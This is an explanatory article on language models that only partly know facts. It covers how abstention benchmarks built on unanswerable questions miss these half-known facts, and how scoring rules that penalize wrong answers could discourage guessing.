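# Unanswerable questions, abstention tests and errors on half-known facts

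## What it means for a language model to half-know a fact

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer factual questions using what training stored in their parameters, the billions of numbers that determine their output. When a model has learned too little about a subject, it can still produce a fluent, specific and false answer, which researchers call a hallucination. It can also abstain, or decline to give a definite answer, for example by replying "I don't know". Many tests of abstention use unanswerable questions, which no model could answer as posed because they ask about invented people or unsolved problems, rest on a false premise, or leave out a detail needed for any answer. Ordinary facts differ in that a model can partly learn them.

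A language model half-knows a fact when the fact has a documented answer but the model recalls it only sometimes, only roughly, or only as a loose association with the right subject. Suppose someone asks a model 20 separate times for the year in which two countries signed a minor treaty, and it answers 1871 nine times, 1872 six times and 1870 five times. The model has clearly learned something about the date, since 20 random guesses would be very unlikely to fall within the same three years. But a user normally asks once and gets one year, stated without any sign of doubt. If the correct year is 1871, that answer has a 55% chance of being wrong.

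### Unstable, rough and misplaced knowledge

Those three conditions often overlap (the treaty shows the first two at once), but they have different causes and researchers have studied them separately.

A model's recall of a fact is unstable when the fact is stored in its parameters but the model produces it only on some attempts or under some wordings. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to separate storage from recall using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they gave a model the original passage, cut off just before the answer, and had it either continue the text or answer a question about it. A fact counted as stored if the model was right in more than half of its gradable attempts on either task. To test recall, they removed the passage and asked four questions, two in each direction, such as where Oasis played its first gig and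 which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A fact counted as recalled only if the model passed all four. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, yet they failed to recall 25–33% of them when they answered without reasoning first. Part of that gap comes from the definitions, since a model had to pass only one of two tasks to show storage but all four questions to show recall. Still, letting models reason before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts that they had stored but could not recall directly, which would be hard to explain if the facts were missing.

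A model can also know a fact only roughly. In *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs*, Wallat, Abdallah and colleagues (2025) asked six models to date historical events from Wikipedia. GPT-4 gave the right year for 77.0% of events and the right day for 56.3%. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B fell from 52.8% to 13.0%. These models are old, and some drop was inevitable because a day is harder to get right than a year. Still, the pattern fits the researchers' description of models that "know" facts "up to a certain precision". Such rough knowledge also complicates grading. Calderon and colleagues used a separate "partially" label for answers that are right at another level of detail.

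In the remaining sense, the model knows the subject well but gets the requested attribute wrong. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, give the example of a model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". Obama and Chicago often occur together in text, and the association that gives the model a right answer about where he studied also leads it to the wrong birthplace. When a model makes up a birthplace for the obscure Brenda Johnston, by contrast, it has nothing to go on. To tell these errors apart, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the point where the model forms its answer, then measured how far its predictions shifted. They classed an error as associated if the shift was larger than the average for correct answers.

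For Llama 3 8B, 1,406 of 8,787 wrong answers (16%) met that test. The share depends on a fairly strict threshold, which some of the correct answers would also fail. Associated errors made up 14% of responses about the most-viewed subjects on Wikipedia and 1% about the least-viewed, so they are concentrated on the people and places that users are likely to ask about.

### A property of the question, or of the question and the model

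Whether a question is unanswerable depends on the question, but whether a fact is half-known also depends on the model. A larger or differently trained model might give a treaty's date correctly every time. The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) separates "model-agnostic unknown" knowledge, which is unknown to humans and so has no correct question-answer pair, from "model-specific unknown" knowledge, which has a documented answer that a particular model lacks. It places "prompt-sensitive known" knowledge, which a model can produce under some wordings but not others, between ignorance and secure knowledge.

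Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, tested five models on 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia, in Arabic and English. They measured overlap as the number of facts in both models' sets divided by the number in either. Between models from different families, the sets of unknown facts overlapped at 0.75–0.91 and the sets of known facts at only 0.16–0.61. Much of this difference arises because each model lacked 67–93% of the facts in each language, and sets that large overlap heavily by chance. Relative to chance, the known sets overlap more. But test builders need the absolute figures, which show that a list of facts one model knows is a poor guide to what another knows. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, argue for this reason that researchers must build such datasets separately for each model. Tests of abstention usually use the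 same labels for every model. In *AbstentionBench*, for example, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) give each question a single label for whether a model should abstain.

### Sorting facts by asking repeatedly

*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) introduced the most influential method for grading a model's knowledge. The study tested whether further training on unfamiliar facts makes a model hallucinate more, so the researchers first had to identify which facts were unfamiliar to the model. They put each question to Google's PaLM 2-S in ten different prompts, each opening with four randomly chosen example questions and answers. For every prompt they collected one "greedy" answer, in which the model takes the most probable next word at each step, and 16 sampled answers, in which the choice of words is partly random,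 for a total of 170 answers per fact. The greedy answers can also differ from one another, because the examples vary between prompts.

| Category | Rule | Share of facts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Every greedy answer is right | 24% | Founder of Science of Mind: always Ernest Holmes |
| MaybeKnown | Some greedy answers are right | 23% | Capital of Toledo District: Punta Gorda (right) or Belmopan (wrong) |
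| WeaklyKnown | No greedy answer is right, but at least one sampled answer is | 17% | Scott McGrew's work: film director, actor, musician and, sometimes, journalist (right) |
| Unknown | No answer is right | 36% | Location of Benedict (Hubbard County): Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington, Texas |

MaybeKnown and WeaklyKnown together cover 40% of the facts and are the closest categories in this scheme to "half-known". The Toledo example shows how the senses of half-knowing can overlap. Belmopan is the capital of Belize, which contains Toledo District, so this unstable recall is also a confusion between related places.

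The categories predict later behaviour fairly well. After Gekhman and colleagues trained the model further, stopping at its best point, it answered at least 95% of HighlyKnown test questions correctly, 53–70% of MaybeKnown ones, 6–14% of WeaklyKnown ones and under 2% of Unknown ones.

Labels in the middle of the scale are much less reliable than those at the ends. Aijaz and colleagues used a shorter version of the test with eight answers per question, calling a fact known if at least 75% were right, weak if at least 25% were, and unknown otherwise. When they drew fresh answers, 98.9% of the unknown labels held but only 59.6% of the weak ones did. Some of these changes are due to chance, since a fact near a cut-off can easily cross it. The cut-offs also differ between studies. Aijaz and colleagues label a fact unknown if the model gets it right once in eight tries, while Gekhman and colleagues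 keep a fact out of Unknown if the model gets it right even once in 170. Researchers who want clearly separated groups sometimes discard the middle, as *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) does by keeping only HighlyKnown and Unknown facts.

### Why agreement needs its own measurement

All four categories depend only on how often a model answers correctly, not on how its wrong answers are distributed. Suppose one model locates Benedict in a dozen different states over 170 attempts, and another answers Louisiana all 170 times. The fact counts as Unknown for both models. Repeating the question would show that the first model doesn't know the answer, but wouldn't distinguish the second from a model that does. A test therefore has to record both how often the answers for each fact are right and how often they agree with one another.

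Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, defined the extreme case, a "self-consistent error", as a wrong greedy answer with the same meaning as all 15 sampled answers. Across nine Qwen and Llama models, errors that varied between samples became much rarer as model size increased, while self-consistent errors held steady or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors also mostly differed between models. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made one.

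Agreement among wrong answers can also be a matter of degree. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, calculates the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem, drawn at random, coincide:

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Here *n* is the number of wrong answers and *nₐ* the number that give wrong answer *a*. If the treaty dates from 1871, the model gave 11 wrong answers, six of one kind and five of the other, so C = (6×5 + 5×4) / (11×10), or about 0.45. Althoubi tested Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off, changing nothing else, and C was higher with reasoning in all ten comparisons. For example, C rose from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model on 500 mathematics problems. The tests covered mathematics and multiple-choice exams, so the result may not hold for half-known dates and names.

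Measuring certainty without correctness is the opposite mistake. *Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models* (Wang and Lu, 2026) places a question within a model's knowledge when the model's word probabilities concentrate on a few options, and beyond it when they spread out. This rule counts a confident mistake as knowledge and has no category in between. Simhi and colleagues measure both, sorting errors by whether the model can produce the right answer under plain prompting and by how certain it is of the wrong one. This isolates errors that a model makes with high certainty even though it can produce the right answer. In this literature, a "confident" error can mean either a wrong answer that the model states without a hedge or one to which it assigns a high probability, and an error can fit one meaning without fitting the other.

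### The basic measures

Most tests grade each response as correct, wrong or abstained. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) uses these grades for SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions with a single answer each. A response that names the wrong footballer is graded wrong even if it adds "I am not totally sure".

A hypothetical test with 60 answerable and 40 unanswerable questions illustrates the other measures. On the answerable questions, a model gives 40 correct answers and 15 wrong ones, and abstains 5 times. On the unanswerable questions, it abstains 32 times and makes up an answer 8 times.

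| Measure | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention recall | Of the questions that call for abstention, the share on which the model abstains | 32 of 40, or 80% |
| Abstention precision | Of the model's abstentions, the share that fall on such questions | 32 of 37, or 86% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | Of the definite answers, the share that are right | 40 of 63, or 63% |
| Hallucination rate (answerable questions) | Of the questions not answered correctly, the share with a wrong answer instead of an abstention | 15 of 20, or 75% |

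Abstention recall has a second definition, which treats errors on half-known facts differently. Kirichenko and colleagues compute it as in the table. *Know Your Limits*, a survey of abstention research by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), also counts each wrong answer to an answerable question as a missed abstention. That adds 15 failures to the denominator and lowers the score from 80% to 58%. Errors on half-known facts are among those 15, so the first definition excludes them however many there are.

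Results from SimpleQA show how much the measures can differ. GPT-4o answered 38.2% of the questions correctly and abstained on 1.0%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% correctly and abstained on 35.0%. But Claude was more accurate on the questions it attempted (44.5% against 38.0%), and the hallucination rates work out at about 98% for GPT-4o and 51% for Claude. The revised benchmark *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) still reports accuracy both overall and on attempted questions, largely because the two can differ.

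When a model attaches a confidence to its answers, we can also measure its calibration, which is how closely that confidence matches how often the answers are right. If a calibrated model gives 100 answers at 75% confidence, 75 of them should be right. Wei and colleagues found that every model they tested overstated its confidence. They also estimated a model's confidence by asking it each question 100 times and counting how often it gave each answer. By this method, the treaty model has 45% confidence in 1871, and it is calibrated if the answers it gives 45% of the time are right 45% of the time.

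Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual score, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.8 means the right answer has higher confidence in 80% of such pairs, and 0.5 is no better than chance. A model can have good calibration and poor discrimination, or the reverse. If it gives every answer 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time, its calibration is perfect but its AUROC is 0.5, so a user can't tell which answers to doubt. Discrimination can also be much worse for some kinds of error than for others. Tan and colleagues scored Llama 3.1 8B's answers to science questions by how much repeated samples varied in meaning. The AUROC was 0.88 when the wrong answers were inconsistent across samples and 0.46, slightly worse than chance, when they were consistent.

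### What a test of honesty has to contain

A plain accuracy score doesn't show whether a model half-knows a fact. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) objects that the dominant way of evaluating hallucination does not distinguish a model that was confidently wrong from one that was wrong but expressed suitable uncertainty. Abstention tests were meant to make this distinction, but a model could decline every question about an invented treaty, score 100% on abstention recall, and then wrongly tell a user that a real treaty dates from 1872.

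Researchers draw different lessons from cases like this about what a test must contain to show that a model is honest about the limits of its knowledge. Some defend unanswerable questions, where any specific answer is a clear failure. Critics of those tests want to find each model's half-known facts and sample them deliberately. A simpler proposal is to keep hard ordinary questions and deduct points for wrong answers. Other researchers doubt that refusal is the right goal, since "around 1871" would serve the user better than "I don't know".

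## The case for unanswerable questions and the objection that they leave a gap

Suppose a vet prescribes 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram for a dog, and the owner asks a chatbot how much to give. The dose depends on the dog's weight, which the owner hasn't mentioned. A model that names a dose has made a mistake, however accurate its information about prednisone is. Kirichenko and colleagues introduce AbstentionBench with this example, which has most of the features that attract test builders to unanswerable questions.

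### Why test builders use them

The same answer key for unanswerable questions works for every model, because the question itself shows that the owner left out the dog's weight. Researchers have to label half-known facts separately for each model, by sampling its answers.

The answer key for unanswerable questions also stays correct for longer. Further training may turn a half-known fact into a known one, and the test builder must then find another, but training won't teach a model the weight of a stranger's dog. Some unanswerable questions do become answerable, when someone solves an open problem or a future event happens, but the builder can spot and replace them without testing any model.

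Unanswerable questions also keep lucky guesses from being counted as knowledge. The model that half-knows the treaty of 1871 gives the right year 45% of the time, and a test that asks only once can't distinguish those answers from secure knowledge. No specific answer can be right when a question is about something made up for the test, as many are in PhantomBench and HalluLens, or has a false premise, such as when George Orwell wrote *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*.

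People do ask such questions. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, note that users' requests are often vague or incomplete. AbstentionBench draws partly on search queries, and its questions include when *Game of Thrones* is coming to Netflix (which assumes that it is) and when "we" last missed a college basketball tournament, with no team named. Tsvilodub and colleagues also gave volunteers 24 questions of this general kind, half of them answerable. The 83 who passed an attention check did well above chance at telling which questions had a definite answer, though they did better on the answerable ones. So it seems fair to expect a model to tell them apart too.

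### From SQuAD 2.0 to AbstentionBench

These tests began with reading comprehension. Every question in a dataset called SQuAD had an answer in the accompanying paragraph, so early systems could do well by picking whichever phrase best fitted the question. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) removed that shortcut with SQuAD 2.0, which added 53,775 questions that the paragraph did not answer.

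Paid workers wrote the new questions, each of which had to fit the paragraph's topic and have a plausible wrong answer in the paragraph. For example, one question asks for the name of a 1937 treaty on whale hunting, which the paragraph mentions but doesn't name. The plausible wrong answer is the Bald Eagle Protection Act, which the paragraph mentions next. The best system scored 66.3 out of 100, compared with 89.5 for people and 48.9 for a system that always declined to answer. About half of all wrong answers to the unanswerable questions matched the plausible wrong answer. The researchers inspected 100 of the "unanswerable" questions and found that 7 did have an answer in the paragraph.

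SQuAD 2.0 tests whether a system can recognize that a passage lacks an answer, but not what the system has in memory. Two datasets from 2023 contain questions with no accompanying passage. SelfAware, by Yin and colleagues, mixes answerable questions with ones that are subjective, speculative or without scientific consensus. Known Unknown Questions, by Amayuelas and colleagues, sorts its questions into types such as future events, unsolved problems, controversies and false premises.

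AbstentionBench, by Kirichenko and colleagues, includes most of the second dataset but leaves out its counterfactual questions, because a model may reasonably speculate about those. It also leaves out SelfAware, whose questions are of several types but aren't labeled by type.

### What AbstentionBench contains

Kirichenko and colleagues shortlisted 82 datasets and settled on 20, including three they made by deleting the background from mathematics and science questions. Some of the 20 have several parts, for a total of 31, which the researchers group into six scenarios.

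| Scenario | Parts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified context | 13 | A counsellor advises Betty and James. Which of them wants to study science? |
| Answer unknown | 5 | Which country will host the 2050 Olympics? |
| False premise | 4 | When did Orwell write *Tom Sawyer*? |
| Subjective | 4 | Who is the most innovative living inventor? |
| Underspecified intent | 3 | When did "we" last miss the tournament? |
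| Stale | 2 | What is the current audience score of a television series? |

The benchmark has over 35,000 questions. That count almost certainly includes the answerable questions mixed in to catch models that decline everything, although one of the benchmark's captions describes them all as unanswerable. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) took up to 500 questions from each of the benchmark's 20 datasets, keeping each dataset's ratio of answerable to unanswerable questions. Of the resulting 8,220 questions, 3,678 (44.7%) were unanswerable.

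Another language model, Llama 3.1 8B, judges whether each response is an abstention. Its instructions define the term broadly, to include responses that correct a false premise and then answer the corrected question, and responses that give an approximate figure with a warning that the model's information may be out of date. The judge agreed with human annotators on 88% of responses and recognised 83% of the abstentions. The judge is also given the benchmark's label for whether the model should abstain, which could sway close decisions even though it is told that the label may be unreliable.

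### Scores in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models, all now old. Average abstention recall ranged from 43% to 71%, and model size made little difference. Llama 3.1 averaged 66% with 8 billion parameters and 68% with 405 billion. Recall varied far more between datasets. It was close to perfect on BIG-Bench Known Unknowns, which has only 46 questions, some of them about future events and unsolved problems. It was close to zero on MediQ, where the researchers had deleted everything about the patient from medical questions. MediQ is multiple-choice, which may have encouraged models to pick an option anyway.

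The most surprising result was that two models trained to reason at length before answering scored lower than models without that training. DeepSeek R1 Distill averaged 46%, compared with 66% for Llama 3.3 70B, the model it was built on. The other reasoning model, s1.1, averaged 43%, compared with 71% for Qwen2.5 32B. The average drop was 24 percentage points, which Kirichenko and colleagues report as 24%.

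Both reasoning models often identified the problem but still answered. On a question about how fast the top of a ladder was sliding down a wall, s1.1 identified that the ladder's length was missing, tried several lengths, and then chose one of the four options.

That weakness has lasted, at least in smaller models. Tsvilodub and colleagues tested reasoning models from six families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and all of them abstained less reliably than the human volunteers. The reasoning models also had a much wider gap between answering well and abstaining well than versions of the same models without reasoning training. They identified the missing information within about the first quarter of their reasoning at most, and then kept reasoning.

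For larger commercial models, the most useful scores come from *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which tested three models released in late 2025 on one dataset per scenario. Newer models have since replaced all three. The table gives their abstention recall.

| Dataset | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Known Unknowns (answer unknown) | 100% | 96% | 83% |
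| BBQ (missing details about people) | 100% | 84% | 96% |
| Known Unknown Questions, controversies (subjective) | 86% | 93% | 100% |
| UMWP (mathematics problems with missing details) | 62% | 68% | 62% |
| QAQA (false premises) | 56% | 59% | 67% |
| FreshQA (stale facts) | 73% | 36% | 20% |

The samples were small, so the differences between models are less informative than they look. The exact percentages are consistent with 23 unanswerable questions for Known Unknowns and 27 for false premises, so Gemini 3's 83% on Known Unknowns would mean four misses. The differences between datasets are much larger. All three models missed about a third of the mathematics problems with missing details, and between a third and almost half of the false premises.

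The FreshQA row needs more caution. Kirichenko and colleagues labelled a question as unanswerable if its answer had changed between the October and December 2024 versions of the dataset. Models trained on later data may have learned the new answers. If Pan and colleagues kept the old labels, that would help explain why Gemini 3 had the lowest recall on FreshQA and the highest accuracy (82%). Pan and colleagues attribute GPT-5.2's low score to overconfidence, and we can't tell from the published figures which explanation is right. Either way, an answer key that depends on what models have learned goes out of date, as one for half-known facts would.

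### The missing category

None of the six scenarios covers half-known facts. The closest is "answer unknown", which Kirichenko and colleagues reserve for questions without a documented, commonly agreed answer. The date of a treaty signed in 1871 is documented, so a question about it doesn't qualify, even if a model gives three different years. Critics can therefore agree that every question in the benchmark is good and still object that a high score gives no information about errors on half-known facts.

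The answerable questions probably include some half-known facts, but their labels penalize a cautious model. If the model declines to date the treaty, the benchmark counts the abstention as needless and the model's abstention precision falls. If it wrongly answers 1872, only a separate measure of accuracy records the mistake.

Arora and colleagues trained small models to say "I don't know" when they were unlikely to solve a mathematics problem. They pointed out that AbstentionBench sorts questions only into answerable and unanswerable, with no category for a problem that has an answer but is too hard for the model. Their models decline those problems too, and the benchmark counts that as an error.

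Only the stale scenario has labels that depend at all on what models know, and FreshQA uses the same cut-off date for every model. The scenario also covers facts that changed after training rather than facts that a model learned badly.

Newer tests mostly keep to the same categories. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) applies the idea to robots, using 6,069 pairs of images and instructions. Some instructions refer to an object that isn't there, and others could refer to more than one object. QuestBench, which Tsvilodub and colleagues used alongside AbstentionBench, uses school mathematics problems with one quantity removed.

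The main exception is EHQ-3000, the dataset behind *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*. It has 750 questions in each of four groups: invented things, events after the model's training, documents with the answer blanked out, and obscure true facts. The last group includes answerable questions about facts that a model might half-know. It was also the hardest group for the 14 models in the main analysis.

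But the researchers chose these facts because they expected models to know little about them, and did not check what each model recalled. They asked each question only once, so the results can't separate half-known facts from unknown ones. Some of the facts were familiar, since the models answered correctly without hedging 23.6% of the time.

The scoring then gives those correct answers less credit than declining to answer. Leaving aside a separate component for calibration, the formula gives 0.75 points for declining or hedging, 0.45 for a plain correct answer and zero for a plain wrong one. This makes sense for invented things, where a correct answer is impossible. For real but obscure facts, it penalizes a model that knows the answer and states it, because the test assumes ignorance instead of measuring it.

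### How an average hides half-known facts

Adding some half-known facts to an existing test wouldn't be enough if the test still reported a single score. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions that a model should decline, of which 900 are unanswerable and 100 are about facts the model half-knows. (Whether declining is the best response to a half-known fact is a separate dispute.) The model declines 95% of the first group and 20% of the second, for a total of 855 + 20 = 875, or 87.5%. That score looks good even though the model gives a definite answer to four out of five half-known questions.

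Now suppose its developers fix most of the problem, and the model declines 80% of the half-known questions. The total rises to 855 + 80 = 935, or 93.5%. A fourfold improvement on half-known facts has added only six points. In general, if a fraction *h* of the questions concern half-known facts, and the model declines a share *u* of the unanswerable questions and *k* of the half-known ones, then

$$\text{score} = (1-h)\,u + h\,k$$

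so each point gained on half-known facts adds only *h* points to the total. With *h* at 10%, raising the rate on unanswerable questions from 95% to 100% would add 4.5 points, three-quarters of what the whole improvement on half-known facts added.

The same improvement would raise the score more if half-known facts made up a larger share of the questions. If they made up a quarter, the score would rise from about 76% to 91%. Averaging over many datasets makes the dilution worse, though. If someone added one dataset of half-known facts to AbstentionBench and weighted all the datasets equally, a rise from 20% to 80% on the new one would add about three points to the average, or two if each of the 31 existing parts counted separately. Reporting the two rates side by side avoids the problem without extra work.

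### Cues in the wording

Another objection is that many unanswerable questions can be recognized by their wording. If so, a model can learn to decline questions worded that way without drawing on its stored knowledge.

SQuAD 2.0 provides early evidence that unanswerable questions are harder for systems when people write them by hand. Rajpurkar and colleagues compared their hand-written questions with two sets that other researchers had generated automatically, one by pairing questions with the wrong paragraph and one by swapping names, numbers and words. The best score on the hand-written set was at least 15 points lower than on either automatic set. In a third dataset, from an earlier study, 65% of the unanswerable examples had a passage with no plausible answer, so a system could recognize them as unanswerable without much reading.

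Current tests still contain similar cues. One AbstentionBench item is a science question with its background deleted, so it asks where "they" met and where "the chain" is heading without saying what either refers to. In EHQ-3000, the researchers replaced the missing part of each document with the word "REDACTED". They later gave models 259 of these documents both with and without the answer. The models held back in 96.6% of cases when the answer was missing and answered correctly in 99.2% when it was present. This rules out blanket refusal, but models that were just reacting to a conspicuous gap would get the same result. The UMWP mathematics problems have no such marker, and the three commercial models declined only 62–68% of them. These were different models on different tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive.

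Questions about half-known facts give no such help. "In what year did the two countries sign the treaty?" reads the same whether the model knows the date perfectly, roughly or not at all. Kirichenko and colleagues got models to abstain more often by using a system prompt, or standing instructions, to tell them to ask for clarification if a question was nonsensical, underspecified or based on a wrong assumption. No similar description could identify questions about half-known facts, because they differ from other questions in how well the model knows the answer.

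These cues make it hard to interpret the results of training models to abstain. R-Tuning (2023) teaches a model to say "I don't know" to questions it gets wrong, and BARREL (2025) trains reasoning models to abstain. Both methods reached refusal rates above 90% on unanswerable questions. A model could reach such rates by detecting that it lacks the answer or by recognising the type of question.

Pan and colleagues recently repeated R-Tuning on two small models. Llama 3.1 8B declined 96% of the unanswerable questions in Known Unknowns, but only 61% of the mathematics problems with missing details and 46% of the questions with false premises. Qwen3-8B declined at least 90% of each. Since Qwen3-8B also did well on the mathematics problems after every other kind of training they tried, much of the difference probably comes from the model rather than R-Tuning.

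Their version of the method also shows how refusal training can leave out half-known facts. They asked the model each training question 256 times and changed the target answer to "I don't know" only if every attempt was wrong. If the model got a fact right just once, the training still taught it to answer. A model trained this way could therefore learn to decline nearly all unanswerable questions while being encouraged to give definite answers about half-known facts. Whether refusal training carries over to such facts has to be tested directly.

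Similarity between training and test questions adds to the doubt. Kirichenko and colleagues acknowledge that Tülu, one of the model families they tested, had been trained by its developers on examples from CoCoNot, which also supplies seven parts of the benchmark. Tsvilodub and colleagues improved abstention by 14.7% on average by rewarding models for stopping once they had worked out whether information was missing. However, they took their training and test questions from the same two benchmarks, so the models had already seen questions in the same style, though not the test questions themselves.

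### What would be lost without them

Cues haven't made these tests easy overall. MediQ's questions had lost all information about the patient, an obvious gap, and the models of 2025 answered them anyway. The commercial models that Pan and colleagues tested still accepted many false premises. On the robot instructions in *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, six models abstained in 41.3% of cases where the object was missing and in 2.6% of cases where the instruction was ambiguous. Giving GPT-5.4 more time to reason made it abstain less. A robot that picks one of two possible objects without asking may do damage, and a test containing only half-known facts wouldn't reveal this problem.

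Some evidence also suggests that the gap matters less in practice than in principle. Across the 14 models scored on EHQ-3000, results for invented things and for obscure true facts had a correlation of 0.91. If that held generally, a test of invented things would at least rank models in roughly the right order. But the scoring rewards declining in both groups, so models that decline a lot would do well on both even if they couldn't tell an invented institute from an obscure real one. The dataset has no matching set of well-known facts to show which models decline too often.

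The stronger defence is that the two kinds of question test different abilities. A model has to detect missing information in the request to decline the question about the dog, but it has to assess the reliability of its own memory to hold back on the treaty. Success at one doesn't guarantee success at the other. A benchmark could cover both by adding a third class for questions that are answerable but beyond the model's reliable knowledge. Test builders would have to identify those questions separately for each model and update them with every new release, which is the work that unanswerable questions let them avoid.

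## The case for hard answerable questions with a penalty for wrong answers

Test builders could also avoid that work by using hard, answerable questions and changing how they mark the answers. On most exams, a student who leaves a question blank gets nothing, while one who guesses may get lucky, so guessing is always the better choice. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that language models are always in this position. If they are right, a model that flatly states one of its three years for the treaty is doing what its tests reward, and adding a few tests with unanswerable questions won't change that.

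### Why guessing pays

Part of the argument concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection. Even if that collection contained no errors, the model would make some, because producing only valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid statements from invalid ones. Any language model can do the second task after a fashion, if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that, apart from some terms that are usually small,

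$$\text{rate of false statements} \;\geq\; 2 \times \text{rate of misclassified statements}$$

A model rarely misspells words because spelling follows patterns, which let it classify spellings well. Birthdays have no such pattern, and each has 364 wrong answers. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This is because the share of facts that appear once is a good estimate of how often the model will meet a fact it has never seen, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. So this part of the theory explains made-up answers about unknown facts better than it explains errors on half-known ones.

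The part about scoring covers both. Later training is supposed to remove false answers, but developers judge the results with benchmarks that mostly give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". If a model has a probability *p* of being right, guessing earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns zero, so guessing scores higher however small *p* is. The treaty model earns 0.45 points on average by naming a year. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten benchmarks from prominent leaderboards. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth, WildBench, might rate it below a helpful reply that contains made-up facts.

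*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the published version of the paper, gives an example of the effect. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and 76.8% wrongly. The newer GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and only 20.8% wrongly, because it declined to answer most of the rest. A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy would put o4-mini first, although it gave almost four times as many wrong answers.

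To see whether such rankings discourage improvements, the researchers tried a simple remedy on four leading models of the time. Each model answered a question twice and abstained if it judged that its two answers disagreed. The shares of wrong answers in the table are calculated as accuracy minus the penalized score, so they may be off by a point.

| Model | Correct, before and after | Wrong, before and after | Score if each error costs 1 point |
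|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.43 → 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.05 → 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.02 → 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.07 → 0.14 |

Accuracy fell for every model, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject a method that removed between a third and two-thirds of the errors. The experiment shows the direction of this incentive, but not whether developers actually reject such methods because of it or how much of today's hallucination it has caused.

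### How the penalty sets a threshold

The remedy is to charge for errors. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *L* points. Answering then earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average, which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). A test builder who wants models to answer only when their chance of being right exceeds some threshold *t* can work backwards and set

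$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}, \qquad\text{so that answering earns}\qquad \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

on average. The table works this out for a model with a 40% chance of being right and one with an 80% chance.

| Chance of being right | No penalty (*t* = 0) | Penalty of 1 (*t* = 0.5) | Penalty of 3 (*t* = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | +0.4 | 0.4 − 0.6 × 1 = −0.2 | 0.4 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4 |
| 0.8 | +0.8 | 0.8 − 0.2 × 1 = +0.6 | 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2 |

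At 80% the model should answer under all three rules, and at 40% it should answer only when errors are free. A model with a 60% chance would gain 0.2 points by answering at *t* = 0.5 and lose 0.6 at *t* = 0.75. (The 2025 paper prints the penalty for *t* = 0.75 as 2. That is a slip, since the paper's own formula gives 3, and a penalty of 2 belongs to a threshold of two-thirds.)

India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT deducted marks for wrong answers, and researchers have long used similar rules to evaluate software. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in each question, so that a model can guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is large. If the penalty is hidden, a model that rarely guesses will do best under a large penalty and one that often guesses will do best under a small one, and developers will argue about which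 penalty is fair. They also want to add the penalty to benchmarks that people already follow, because a dozen accuracy scores can easily outweigh a separate hallucination test.

The 2026 version rewards abstentions instead of penalizing wrong answers. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns *t*, and a wrong answer earns nothing. This leads to the same decisions: if *t* is 0.75, for example, a model that is 80% sure should answer, because its expected score is 0.8.

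Stating the rule changed the comparison between the two OpenAI models. When the instructions said never to abstain, GPT-5-mini answered 21.8% of the questions correctly and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5-mini had apparently scored lower on accuracy only because it declined questions it could sometimes get right. The double-checking method also improved all four leading models' scores once the question stated the rule, even with no penalty. The improvement with no penalty is less impressive, because in that case the researchers had the model choose the better of its two answers and never abstain.

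### SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience

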